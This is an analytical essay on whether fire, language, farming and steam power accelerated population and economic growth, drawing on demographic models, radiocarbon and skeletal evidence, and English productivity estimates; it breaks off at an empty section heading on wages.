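Stone tools became about twice as complex over some 700,000 years, then hardly changed while population rose more than two-hundredfold. By then people were applying their ingenuity to crops and metal. *Complexity and technological evolution* disputes the claim that technology must become more complex as it accumulates. Counts of the steps in toolmaking are good evidence that people passed on difficult skills, but a poor guide to how fast their economies grew.

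### How many people it takes to keep a skill

If people could talk and innovations still kept disappearing, perhaps there were too few people to keep them going. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich worked out this idea in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Suppose everyone in a group tries to copy its best toolmaker. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but a few turn out better through luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of those. A larger group makes more attempts and so has a better chance of an exceptional one. In Henrich's model, average skill changes in each generation by

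−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much copies vary. When the sum is negative, the skill decays. A skill for which α is eight times β needs about 1,700 learners to survive, and one for which α is nine times β needs about 4,500.

Henrich's test case was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 8,000 years ago. It had perhaps 4,000 inhabitants when Europeans arrived, enough to keep the easier of those two skills but not the harder. Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits that Europeans ever described. Henrich argued that they had probably lost technologies including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, fishing spears and boomerangs.

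Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (2009). They simulated many small groups that exchanged migrants, and found that skills built up where groups lived close together or people moved often, because connected groups behave like one larger group. Using genetic data, they estimated that Europe 45,000 years ago was about as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa had been when modern behaviour first appeared there. Population density could therefore explain why innovation was so patchy, without the need for a mutation. The *Pan-African model* is consistent with this, since its simulated southern African population peaks around 80,000 years ago, during the burst of engraving. However, Klein pointed out that most African populations seem to have shrunk in the drought between about 60,000 and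 30,000 years ago, when they would need to have grown to explain a change 45,000 years ago.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and three colleagues argued that both models work only under implausible conditions. They said that hunter-gatherers learn largely from their parents, and that a child who copies only a parent gains nothing from living in a larger population. Comparisons of recent hunter-gatherers also mostly failed to show that larger populations had more complex tools. Henrich and several co-authors replied that people often learn from their parents first and then improve by copying others, which is enough for population size to matter.

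Henrich's model is also limited because it treats a skill as a single quantity that goes up or down. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* instead measures complexity by how much the parts of a technique depend on one another. When they depend on one another heavily, improving one part can spoil the rest, so having more people tinker with the technique helps less.

The archaeology of Tasmania is also disputed. Excavations show that Tasmanians once made bone points and ate fish, and had stopped doing both by about 3,000 years ago. There is no direct evidence that they ever had most of the other items they are said to have lost. Wood, skin and fibre rarely survive, and the longer list is based largely on what mainland Australians used in recent times. Mainlanders may have adopted some of those items after rising seas cut Tasmania off. Some archaeologists think Tasmanians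 gave up fish because seals and shellfish were a better use of their time, and needed fewer bone tools for making clothes as the climate warmed. Very small, isolated groups probably do lose some difficult skills, but Tasmania is weaker evidence of this than its fame suggests.

Even if Henrich is right, the feedback from group size to knowledge is weak. In his formula, doubling the group adds the same amount to each generation's improvement, whether it grows from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million. In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, every doubling multiplies the growth rate.

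### The long delay

This estimate assumes that language was in general use by 100,000 BC. If a million people were alive then, the population grew by an average of about 0.0015% a year to reach the standard figure of four million in 10,000 BC. Even if there were only 100,000 people, far fewer than Deevey's estimates imply, the average was about 0.004% a year, a ninth of the rate between 10,000 BC and AD 1. Some of the growth before 10,000 BC came from the one-off gain in land as people settled Australia, much of Eurasia and the Americas. Language may well have helped them get there, but any lasting acceleration in population growth was small.

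A runaway process can look flat for a very long time, so the delay alone doesn't rule one out. Suppose language started one 135,000 years ago, with the growth rate doubling each time population doubled and population heading to infinity about now. Population would then have grown about elevenfold by 10,000 BC and another sixfold by AD 1. On the standard figures, the second increase was more than fortyfold. Matching the sixfold increase would require doubling the estimate for 10,000 BC and cutting the one for AD 1 by nearly three-quarters, which is about as far as HYDE's error ranges allow. More likely, something besides this feedback between population and growth raised the growth rate after 10,000 BC.

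Changing the date of language does little to support the claim that it caused runaway growth. If language emerged about 45,000 years ago, as Klein proposed, some 33,000 years still passed before farming. If Mesoudi's suggestion is right, the gap was closer to 600,000 years. If the feedback started only when enough people were in contact with one another, as Scerri and Will's "critical mass" implies, then the acceleration came from whatever increased their numbers or brought them together. Researchers also can't compare societies with and without language, since all known societies have it.

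Language was probably necessary for every later acceleration in growth. It is also more plausibly part of the feedback than fire is, because farmers and engineers could hardly have built on one another's discoveries without it. But it is a poor example of a technology that changed growth soon after people adopted it.

### Is AI more like language than steam?

Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, argue that AI belongs with language because it extends thinking, whereas steam extended muscle. They mostly compare AI with writing and printing, which came tens of thousands of years after speech, and say little about spoken language.

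Their mathematics doesn't establish a link to growth. They model intellectual output as a product of human ability, accessible knowledge and effort, each raised to some power. Writing and printing increase accessible knowledge by a fixed proportion, while AI multiplies ability and effort. They then define a revolution as a gain above some threshold, but don't test the model against any growth figures. Each technology produces a one-off gain because the equations leave out the feedback that makes language interesting as a precedent, in which knowledge grows faster as output rises.

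AI resembles language in what it works on, and it could plausibly speed up discovery by combining existing ideas. But language is a less encouraging guide to timing than steam. Steam took about 80 years to have its main effect on British productivity, while language seems to have preceded any clear acceleration by at least tens of thousands of years. Fang and colleagues argue that AI spreads much faster, noting that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. That is a good reason to expect AI's effects sooner, but it also makes AI less like language.

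## The adoption of farming

Farming is a stronger precedent than fire or language, because population growth clearly picked up around the time people adopted it. On the standard figures, the world's population grew by no more than about 0.004% a year before 10,000 BC, and by about 0.037% a year between then and AD 1. Growth would still have accelerated even if those figures contained large errors. But the last ice age ended at about the same time, and a warmer world could have fed more people whether or not they farmed.

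### Where farming began, and how slowly

People in several parts of the world began farming independently. They started by cultivating wild plants, which changed over many generations of sowing and harvesting until they depended on people. Domesticated wheat, for instance, holds on to its ripe grain instead of scattering it. The table gives rough archaeological dates for four regions. People also domesticated crops in the Andes, New Guinea and sub-Saharan Africa.

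| Region | Early crops | First cultivation | Heavy reliance on crops | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | Wheat, barley, lentils | 9500 BC | 7500 BC | 2,000 |
| China | Rice, millet | 8000 BC | 4500 BC | 3,500 |
| Mexico and Central America | Maize | 7000 BC | 2000 BC | 5,000 |
| Eastern North America | Squash, sunflower, later maize | 3000 BC | AD 1000 | 4,000 |

Ignorance doesn't explain these gaps. *Stone Age Economics* (Weisdorf, 2003) cites the botanist Jack Harlan's view that foragers already knew enough to grow plants from seed. Foragers in northern Germany lived within 125 miles of farming villages for 1,300 years before taking up farming. The two ways of life also overlapped. Some foragers weeded around the wild grasses they harvested, and Aboriginal Australians burned off vegetation to encourage the grasses they ate.

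Climate probably explains why nobody had relied on crops earlier. Richerson (2001), in *Was agriculture impossible during the Pleistocene*, argues that ice-age conditions made farming impossible, and that once the climate improved, farming became compulsory in the long run. The Holocene, the warmer period that followed, had a more stable climate and more carbon dioxide in the air, which helps plants grow. This would explain why separate peoples began farming within a few thousand years of one another, after tens of thousands of years in which none had.

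Because farming was adopted slowly, the delay before growth sped up depends on whether it is measured from when people first planted crops or from when they came to depend on them. If growth sped up in Southwest Asia in 7500 BC, it did so 2,000 years after people there first planted crops, but as soon as they depended on them.

### Why farming should speed up growth

A field of cereals yields far more food than the same area of forest or grassland. Jared Diamond estimates in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that an acre can typically feed 10 to 100 times as many farmers and herders as foragers.

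Farmers could also have children closer together. *Explaining the Neolithic Demographic Transition* (Bocquet-Appel, 2008) draws on evidence that a breastfeeding mother becomes fertile again after three or four months of taking in more energy than she uses. Cereals and lentils gave women more energy, and women who stayed in one place used less of it walking and carrying children. The Nunamiut of northern Alaska settled down between 1950 and 1965, and their birth rate rose sharply within a generation. Their birth rate tended to be higher when they imported more cereals.

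Bocquet-Appel also compared 172 Native American societies in western North America. Population was denser where people moved less and where more of their food came from farming. He used density as a stand-in for fertility, but farming would raise density even if it had no effect on births.

Neither advantage guarantees a lasting acceleration. If farming lets a valley feed 1,000 people instead of 100, its population grows to 1,000 and stops. For growth to stay faster, farmers would have to keep raising the limit more quickly than foragers could. They might well manage this, because they can breed better crops and dig canals, and a denser population has more people to come up with ideas. Weisdorf adds that farmers' surpluses fed craftsmen, priests and officials, whose work led to writing and metallurgy.

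### What skeletons and genes show

Bocquet-Appel used cemeteries to look for the rise in births. Where women have more children, young people make up more of the population, and so more of the dead. Of the skeletons aged five or over, he measured the share aged 5 to 19. He left out younger children because cemeteries tend to contain too few of them. In 133 cemeteries across the northern hemisphere, the change in this share implies that the birth rate rose from 40.3 to 53.1 per 1,000 people over about a thousand years.

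*When the world's population took off* puts the increase at about two births per woman. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a much larger one for the Levant, from 4.5 births to 10, about as high as demographers have recorded anywhere. *The first baby boom* (2006) describes a study of 60 prehistoric cemeteries that also found a rise in births in the Americas, where people had domesticated plants independently.

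But cemeteries don't show how death rates changed. If deaths had stayed at 40.3 per 1,000 while births rose to 53.1, the population would have grown by 1.28% a year and doubled every 55 years. A village of 100 people would have grown to more than 30 million in a thousand years. Deaths must therefore have risen almost as much as births, and Bocquet-Appel thinks this happened early enough to keep growth only slightly above zero for most of the transition. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* suggests several reasons, including new diseases, contamination with faeces, less breastfeeding and a poorer diet. The cemeteries are good evidence that farmers had more children, but not that their numbers grew faster for long.

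Geneticists try to measure past population growth from DNA. Mutations accumulate at a roughly steady rate, so researchers can estimate when family lines branched, and a burst of branching suggests that a population was expanding. In *Rapid, global demographic expansions after the origins of agriculture* (2011), Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain applied this method to DNA that people inherit only from their mothers, separating lineages associated with farmers from those associated with foragers. According to the abstract, reprinted in Khan's *Europeans as Middle Eastern farmers*, farming made possible a fivefold increase in population growth compared with earlier expansions of foragers.

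The start of population growth matches the start of farming best in West Africa. *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions* (Hawks, 2011) quotes a genetic study's estimate that growth there took off about 4,600 years ago, close to the archaeological date for the start of farming. The margin of error on the growth estimate is wide, from 3,000 to 10,000 years ago. Southern African foragers showed no growth over the past 20,000 years. Hawks was less convinced by the study's European results. Migrants had replaced much of Europe's population since the ice age, so he doubted that the DNA of living Europeans could reveal how fast the earlier foragers had grown in number.

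Population growth may also have been partly a cause of farming. In *An earlier revolution*, Leonardi, Barbujani and Manica (2017) compared the genomes of living peoples in Africa, Southeast Asia and Siberia. 20,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed, the ancestors of today's food producers already had larger populations than the ancestors of today's foragers. The difference grew further between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, around or just before the start of food production. Perhaps people in large and growing populations were the ones who needed to farm. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* makes this case for one of the regions in the table.

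### Did farmers outgrow the foragers of their time?

Gignoux's team compared farmers with foragers who lived mostly during the ice age. To separate the effect of farming from that of the climate, researchers need to compare farmers with foragers who also lived in the warm Holocene.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly made that comparison in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*. They assembled 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, whose inhabitants were foragers. Each measurement gives a range of possible dates, so they added up the probabilities for all the samples to get a curve of human activity over time. They corrected the curve because older material is more likely to have decayed, then fitted a constant growth rate to the period from 13,000 to 6,000 years ago.

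The rate was 0.041% a year, which doubles a population in about 1,700 years. Published radiocarbon curves for European societies that were farming or adopting farming showed about the same growth, as did one for Australia, where people remained foragers. Zahid and colleagues concluded that global climate or human biology had determined the growth rate, and that farming had not raised it.

They also calculated how sensitive such slow growth is to small changes in fertility. With death rates like those of recent foragers, women need an average of 4.11 births to produce growth of 0.04% a year. An average of 4.15 would double the rate. If farming really added two births per woman, a rise in deaths must have almost exactly offset them.

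Their result still allows for an acceleration when the ice age ended. If the world's population had always grown by 0.04% a year to reach a billion in 1800, only a handful of people would have been alive around 50,000 years ago. Zahid and colleagues accept that the population was small then, and think it probably shrank in the coldest part of the ice age. Growth must have been slower on average before the Holocene, but they think the warmer climate explains the change better than farming does.

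There are good reasons to doubt that farming made no difference. The European data cover roughly 8,000 to 4,000 years ago and overlap with the data for the other main population, in Wyoming and Colorado, by only about 2,000 years. Growth in Wyoming and Colorado levelled off after 6,000 years ago and then reversed, although a curve for North America as a whole shows no such decline.

Small differences in growth rates also produce large differences in population over thousands of years. The estimated growth rate for North America as a whole is 0.05% a year, give or take 0.03 percentage points. If two populations start at the same size and their growth rates differ by 0.03 points, one will be 20 times as large as the other after 10,000 years.

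Population densities suggest that farming made a difference of this kind. According to the later estimates Guinnane cites, at most about six million people lived in North America north of Mexico before European contact, or roughly 0.3 per square kilometre. Europe had about eight per square kilometre in 1500. If both populations had grown at the same rate since before farming, Europe would have been at least 25 times as densely populated as North America when everyone was a forager. That is hard to believe, even though people reached the Americas much later and the figures for both continents are rough.

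Radiocarbon curves could miss such a difference because they usually give each settlement equal weight, however many people lived there. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) compared the settlements of known farmers and foragers, and estimated that a farming settlement housed two to eight times as many people. If a region switched entirely from camps to villages over the 4,000 years of the European data, correcting for settlement size would add between 0.02 and 0.05 percentage points to its annual growth rate, which could more than double a measured rate of 0.04%.

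In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) question what the curves measure. Anthropologists have recorded population growth of 1.4% a year among the Agta of the Philippines and 2% among the Aché of Paraguay. Tax records show that Sámi hunter-gatherers in northern Scandinavia also grew by 1–3% a year at times in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but these periods ended in crashes. One crash, between 1645 and 1655, coincided with complaints about hunger and scarce game.

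To test whether radiocarbon dating could detect such swings, Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years and drew 5,000 artificial dates from it. The resulting curve smoothed out the swings and showed only the average number of people the land could support. They conclude that the tiny growth rates in real curves reflect slow changes in that average and are weak evidence about births and deaths.

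This weakens Zahid's calculation of births per woman, but long-run growth depends on slow changes in how many people the land could support. It also suggests how foragers and farmers could have grown at similar rates for different reasons. The climate may have improved hunting and gathering in Wyoming, while people in Europe got more food from the same land by planting it. Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that foragers can't keep growing in numbers unless nature becomes more productive. That is hard to reconcile with Australia's curve, which rises by 0.04% a year throughout the last 5,000 years. Perhaps people there kept finding ways to use more of what grew wild.

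### Booms and busts

The most useful comparison is between the same places before and after farming arrived. Stephen Shennan and colleagues tried this for central and northwestern Europe in *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe* (2013). They found that populations in many regions rose quickly after the first farmers appeared and fell sharply some centuries later. The falls didn't coincide with changes in climate, so the researchers suspected that the cause was within the farming societies.

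Downey's team, which included Shennan, then combined 8,023 radiocarbon dates from 24 regions. Farming reached some of these regions more than a thousand years later than others, so the team counted years from when farming arrived in each one. On average, the population grew by 0.172% a year for 420 years and then shrank by 0.024% a year for 840 years, losing about a fifth of its people. In some regions, including Britain, the losses approached the 30–60% caused by the Black Death.

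Downey and colleagues also checked the radiocarbon curve against skeletons from 101 cemeteries. The typical share of skeletons aged 5 to 19 rose from 16% among foragers to 27% among farmers, and changes in this share closely matched changes in the curve. This makes it less likely that the boom is an artefact of farmers leaving more durable rubbish. However, there are too few cemeteries to confirm the collapse.

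Other regions also had booms, but the timing varied. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds a marked change in growth about 100 years after the earliest evidence of rice farming. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* dates the start of growth to 8,100 years ago, the peak to 7,500 years ago and the end of a long decline to about 6,450 years ago. In southern Scandinavia, *Subsistence and population development from the Middle Neolithic B* identifies a boom between 2150 and 1900 BC, well over a thousand years after farming arrived there.

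These cycles largely explain how early farmers could have outgrown foragers for centuries and still ended up with Zahid's long-run rate. For example, a region of 1,000 people might normally grow by 0.04% a year. If farming arrives and sets off Downey's average boom and decline, the population rises to about 2,060 and then falls to about 1,680, after which growth returns to 0.04%. Without the boom, the population would have reached about 1,660 by the end of the decline.

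| Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| The 420-year boom | 0.172% |
| The boom and the decline, 1,260 years | 0.041% |
| 10,000 years that include the boom and the decline | 0.040% |
| 10,000 years that include the boom but no decline | 0.046% |
| 10,000 years at the normal rate | 0.040% |

An archaeologist who studied only the boom would conclude that farming had quadrupled growth, but the ten-thousand-year average would show no effect. An effect would be hard to see in that average even if the region had kept all its gains. A much faster boom would also leave little trace. If the region had grown by 1.28% a year for a century, the rate that the cemeteries would imply if deaths had not risen, its population would have multiplied by 3.6, but the ten-thousand-year average would still be only 0.052% a year.

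Zahid's long averages therefore can't rule out a one-off gain from farming. They are better evidence against a large and lasting acceleration, since a region growing by 0.172% a year for 10,000 years would multiply its population about 30 million times.

Downey's figures suggest a smaller acceleration. Before farming arrived, the forager population in these 24 regions grew by about 0.012% a year, less than a third of the average rate over the boom and decline. A single trend through all the farming sites gives 0.092% a year, but that is probably too high because some of the dates come from old wood and fall before farming arrived. Even the lower average rate doesn't account for the larger size of farming settlements. On this evidence, farming at least tripled the population growth rate in central and northwestern Europe for more than a thousand years.

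### Why farming spread without making people richer

Early farmers seem to have worked harder than foragers and eaten no better. Weisdorf cites studies of recent societies in which foragers spent less time getting food than farmers using simple methods. De Long cites skeletal evidence that early farmers were also shorter, though childhood disease, like a poor diet, can stunt growth.

Samuel Bowles compared the returns from farming and foraging in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (2011). He estimated the calories people obtained per hour of work, including time spent processing and storing food, and allowed for the risk and delay of waiting for a harvest. The estimates are uncertain, but he found no sign that the first farmers were more productive per hour than foragers. Cereals could still produce more food per hectare, because farmers put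 many more hours of work into each hectare.

This leaves the question of why anyone switched. Weisdorf cites a count of 38 competing explanations, from population pressure to the desire for delicacies to serve at feasts. He proposes that people accepted longer hours in exchange for goods that specialists could make once farmers were feeding them. That may help explain how farming societies developed, but specialists seem more like a result of large harvests than a reason to start farming.

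Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi give a more persuasive account of the early stages in *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013). Foragers usually shared what they caught, so anyone who cleared and planted a field would have had to share the harvest with people who had done none of the work. Private property would have solved this problem, but wild game and scattered plants are harder to mark off and defend than crops, houses and livestock. In Bowles and Choi's simulations, farming and private property were unlikely to take hold at first, but each made the other more workable, and groups that had both could then spread.

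Farmers also spread by outnumbering their neighbours. Fu, Rudan and colleagues (2012), in *Complete Mitochondrial Genomes Reveal Neolithic Expansion into Europe*, note that ancient DNA supports a migration of farmers from the Near East who largely replaced Europe's foragers. A society in which everyone is a little worse off can still displace a healthier one if it has ten times as many people. Once a valley holds ten times as many people as foraging could feed, they can't all return to foraging.

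We would expect all this in a Malthusian economy. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor tested whether better technology had raised population density or incomes. They compared countries in AD 1, 1000 and 1500, using the number of years since each had adopted farming as an indicator of its level of technology. Because dense populations might have caused early farming, they also predicted when each country would have started from the wild plants and animals available for domestication. Countries with an earlier start or better land had denser populations, but their incomes were not reliably higher.

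The result is plausible but less certain than the data make it look. The population figures come from McEvedy and Jones, whose assumptions about each country's economy could have created some of the link between farming and population density. The income figures come from Maddison, and for much of the world before 1500 they are guesses close to subsistence level. Where he assigned countries similar incomes, the figures could hardly show that technology had made some of them richer.

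### One-off gain or lasting acceleration?

If countries that adopted farming earlier really were more densely populated in AD 1500, as Ashraf and Galor report, farmers must have kept finding ways to feed more people long after they first adopted crops. If farming had brought only a one-off gain, which each country completed within a thousand years or so, a country that had farmed for 8,000 years by AD 1500 should have been no denser than one that had farmed for 4,000.

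World population figures can't show whether farming caused a lasting acceleration in growth or a series of one-off gains, because farming reached different regions at different times. On the standard figures, population rose about 42-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1. If farming had eventually allowed each region to support 42 times as many people, and regions had adopted it one after another over those 10,000 years, world population would have grown by an average of about 0.037% a year even if every region stopped growing once it had filled up. These one-off gains would have looked like a lasting acceleration for as long as there were new lands to farm.

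Both processes were probably at work. A 42-fold gain is within Diamond's range, but the first European farmers gained much less, judging by the size of their settlements and the declines that followed their booms. Later farmers supported denser populations with ploughs, irrigation and better crops. Farming also continued to spread for a very long time. Lankheet (2026) traces the expansion of Bantu speakers across sub-Saharan Africa in the DNA of their descendants, and Hawks links farming there to a large rise in population after 5,000 years ago.

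World population growth became roughly ten times as fast around the end of the ice age and stayed faster for thousands of years. Farming probably caused much of this increase. A better climate seems to have helped forager populations grow too, but foraging could not have fed 170 million people even in a better climate. In individual regions, the clearest effect was a population boom within a few centuries of farming's arrival, often followed by a decline.

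There is much less evidence that farming set off runaway growth. If feedback had doubled the growth rate each time population doubled, the rate would have risen about 42-fold, as population did. Since growth averaged 0.037% a year over that period, it would have been well over 0.1% by AD 1, yet on the standard figures it averaged only 0.061% over the next 1,500 years. Even the increase from 0.037% to 0.061% may only reflect an error in the population figure for AD 1. A weaker feedback is still possible, but population continued to take more than a thousand years to double, and farmers would not have noticed any change in their lifetimes.

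## Industrialisation

Industrialisation, the shift from farming and handwork to machines, factories and fossil fuels, began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Unlike farming, it eventually made growth fast enough for people to notice. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), income per person in Britain and Sweden barely grew between the early fourteenth century and the early eighteenth, despite inventions such as the printing press. Since the early nineteenth century it has grown by about 1.5% a year in both countries, doubling roughly every 47 years.

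Economists and historians agree that the acceleration of growth during industrialisation has lasted, but they still disagree about when it began and how much of it any one technology caused. Earlier economies also had bursts of growth. Jón Steinsson, an economist at Berkeley, mentions ancient Greece and Rome, where growth lasted a few hundred years before living standards fell back. Modern growth has been much faster and has reached far more of the world.

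### When productivity began to grow

Total output can rise just because there are more workers or machines. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates productivity in England for each decade from 1250 to 1870 to find when the English began to produce more from the same resources. The estimates are based mainly on wages and population, which are among the best-recorded figures for such a long period.

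Their method uses the Malthusian link between population and wages. Between 1250 and 1300 the population grew and wages fell. During the next century and a half of frequent plagues, including the Black Death, the population halved and wages rose steeply. After 1450 the population recovered and wages fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels.

On a graph of wages against population, these points lie close to a single downward-sloping line. Economists call it a labour demand curve because it shows what employers will pay at each size of workforce. Productivity growth would have let employers pay the same number of workers more, but between 1300 and 1630 wages at a given population did not rise. During the seventeenth century the points began to move up and to the right, meaning that England had more people than before at the same wages. The size of this shift in the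 curve measures the growth of productivity.

Bouscasse and colleagues took the slope of the curve from the Black Death, which cut the population suddenly for reasons that had little to do with the economy. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and skipped the 1350s, because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages down. In its simplest form, their equation is

log productivity = log wage + 0.70 × log population + constant

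If the population grows by 10% and productivity doesn't change, wages should fall by about 6.5%. If wages stay the same instead, productivity must have risen by about 7%.

They then fitted a model in which average productivity growth could change twice, once in 1810 and once at any time between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date for the earlier change was 1600, but in the simplest version of the model there was a 27% chance that it came after 1680. Their preferred estimates are no growth before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Growth of 5% a decade is only about 0.5% a year. Total output grew several times faster, because the workforce and the stock of machinery were growing too.

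"No growth" means growth too slow to detect. World population figures imply that productivity grew by about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is well within the margin of error.

Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of "When did Growth Begin?"*, asks whether it is anachronistic to assume a competitive labour market so early. Medieval serfs, for example, could not freely leave for a better-paid job. Bouscasse and colleagues used the wages of unskilled building workers partly because their work was relatively voluntary. They point out that if employers always underpaid by the same proportion, the results would not change. If workers became freer to bargain, their higher pay would look like higher productivity, but the error would be small as long as the change was slow.

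Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity in England rose by 95% between 1500 and 1850. Gregory Clark, whose wage data they used, had measured productivity differently, as a weighted average of wages, land rents and returns on capital, because an economy can pay more for its labour, land and capital only if it produces more with them. His series implies that England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. That is hard to believe, because the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that productivity in farming alone rose by 162% between 1500 and 1850, and Clark himself called the swings in his series "quite inexplicable" unless they were measurement error. Clark and his critics are closer on timing, since Robinson notes that Clark dates the start of growth to the 1630s or 1640s.

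Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors put the start of growth much earlier, estimating that British income per person grew slowly but steadily from 1270. Income per person can rise without any gain in productivity if people work more days or a plague leaves more land for each survivor. But neither explains much of this growth, because by about 1630 the English population and the length of the working year were both back to roughly their 1300 levels. The disagreement about the late Middle Ages seems to be real, but the growth in question is so slow that the Nobel Prize background, which uses Broadberry's data, calls it almost indiscernible.

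### Why the break at 1810 depends on land

Different versions of the model all give 1600 as the most likely start, but their estimates of what happened around 1810 vary much more. The table gives productivity growth per decade in four versions.

| What the model includes | From 1600 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and workers | 4% | 19% |
| Land, workers and capital | 3% | 16% |
| The same, but land can matter less after 1760 | 2% | 5% |
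| The same, with changes in days worked per year | 3% | 6% |

Earlier drafts also gave different growth rates. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) quotes an abstract that gives 4% a decade followed by a rapid acceleration. Steinsson's essay gives 3% and then 4%, which is barely an acceleration.

Most of the difference comes from the model's assumptions about land. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, yet wages went up. If land was still as scarce and as necessary as before, productivity must have grown very fast to stop wages from collapsing. But if land had become less important, the extra people would have pushed wages down less, and smaller gains in productivity would have been enough.

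Bouscasse and colleagues used land rents to decide between these possibilities. Labour and capital grew explosively after 1760, which should have made land much more valuable. Rents rose only modestly, so land must have been becoming less important to production. In their model, a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% before industrialisation but by only 0.29% in 1860. When the population grows by 10%, productivity has to rise by about 5.3% to keep wages steady at the earlier value, but by only 2.8% at the later one.

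Coal was the reason, because it is mined from underground, while pasture for horses, food for workers and forest for firewood all take up land. The figures here are the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales, in petajoules.

| Year | Coal | All other sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 7 | 58 |
| 1700 | 84 | 85 |
| 1750 | 141 | 90 |
| 1800 | 409 | 108 |
| 1850 | 1,689 | 146 |

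The escape from dependence on land counts as productivity growth in the simpler models and as structural change in the preferred one. Either way, it happened because people had learned to use a new source of energy, so the low figure of 5% a decade doesn't mean that technology contributed little.

Bouscasse and colleagues credit the steam engine with this change, but coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, before steam engines were in practical use. In 1800 Britain's engines had a total of 35,000 horsepower. Even if they had all run nonstop and been as inefficient as the earliest models, they would have used less than a third of that year's coal, so most of it must have been burned for heat. The model also holds land's importance constant until the 1760s, although coal's share of energy had risen from about a tenth in 1560 to three-fifths in 1750. Some of the productivity growth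 that seems to begin in 1600 may have been an early effect of burning coal instead of wood.

### How much steam contributed

The steam engine is still the usual example of a general-purpose technology that transformed an economy. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but it spread slowly. Crafts reports that steam matched water power only in 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower and steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

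For a long time, steam power was too expensive for most users. Engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and his burned 12.5. Later high-pressure engines needed five, but they required better boilers, which became practical for textile mills in the 1840s. In a Lancashire mill, a year of steam power cost about £20 per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 by 1870.

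Crafts measured steam's effect with growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among its sources. The method multiplies the growth of each input by its share of national income, adds up the results, and treats the remaining growth in output as productivity growth. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) applies it to 1830 to 1860, when British output grew by 2.3% a year. Labour grew by 1.3% a year and earned about 60% of income, so it contributed 0.78 percentage points. Capital grew by 2.9% a year and earned 30%, so it contributed 0.87 points. Land added 0.01 points. The remaining 0.64 points were productivity growth.

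The same calculation gives productivity growth of 0.32% a year for 1770–1800 and 0.38% for 1800–1830. From 1800 to 1860, growth averaged about 5% a decade. Bouscasse and colleagues got almost the same result for 1810–1860 from wages and population, which makes a modest acceleration more credible. Historians once believed the acceleration was much sharper, but they revised their estimates when better output figures showed how much of the economy had hardly changed. In 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13.4% of workers.

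Crafts estimated steam's contribution to growth by adding the contribution of investment in engines and railways to the savings from making them cheaper to run. The table shows the total in percentage points of annual growth in output per worker.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
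| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

His 2020 paper raises the last two totals to 0.41 and 0.31, but the peak is still in 1850–1870, at least 80 years after Watt's patent. Railways accounted for about two-thirds of the peak effect. Output per worker grew by 0.31% a year between 1800 and 1830 and by 0.92% a year between 1830 and 1860. Steam can explain a little over a third of that rise in the growth rate.

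Growth accounting leaves out spillovers, the gains that a technology brings to other industries without earning anything for its owners. Crafts thinks steam had few of these before 1850. Inventors originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power, and canals had allowed Birmingham and Manchester to become industrial centres before the railways arrived. Spillovers probably grew later in the century, when smoother-running engines made bigger factories practical and steamships made trade cheaper. Including them would raise the estimate of steam's effect on growth and put more of that effect after 1850.

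Growth accounting also does not explain why labour and capital grew. People invest more when there are better machines to buy, and the method attributes much of the resulting growth to capital. But it can also overstate a technology's contribution, because the money invested in railways would otherwise have been invested elsewhere. An alternative measure, the social saving, compares the cost of doing the same work with and without an invention. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) cites an estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

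Steam therefore came too late to have started the acceleration, though it helped growth to continue and made it faster after 1830.

### Why wages lagged behind

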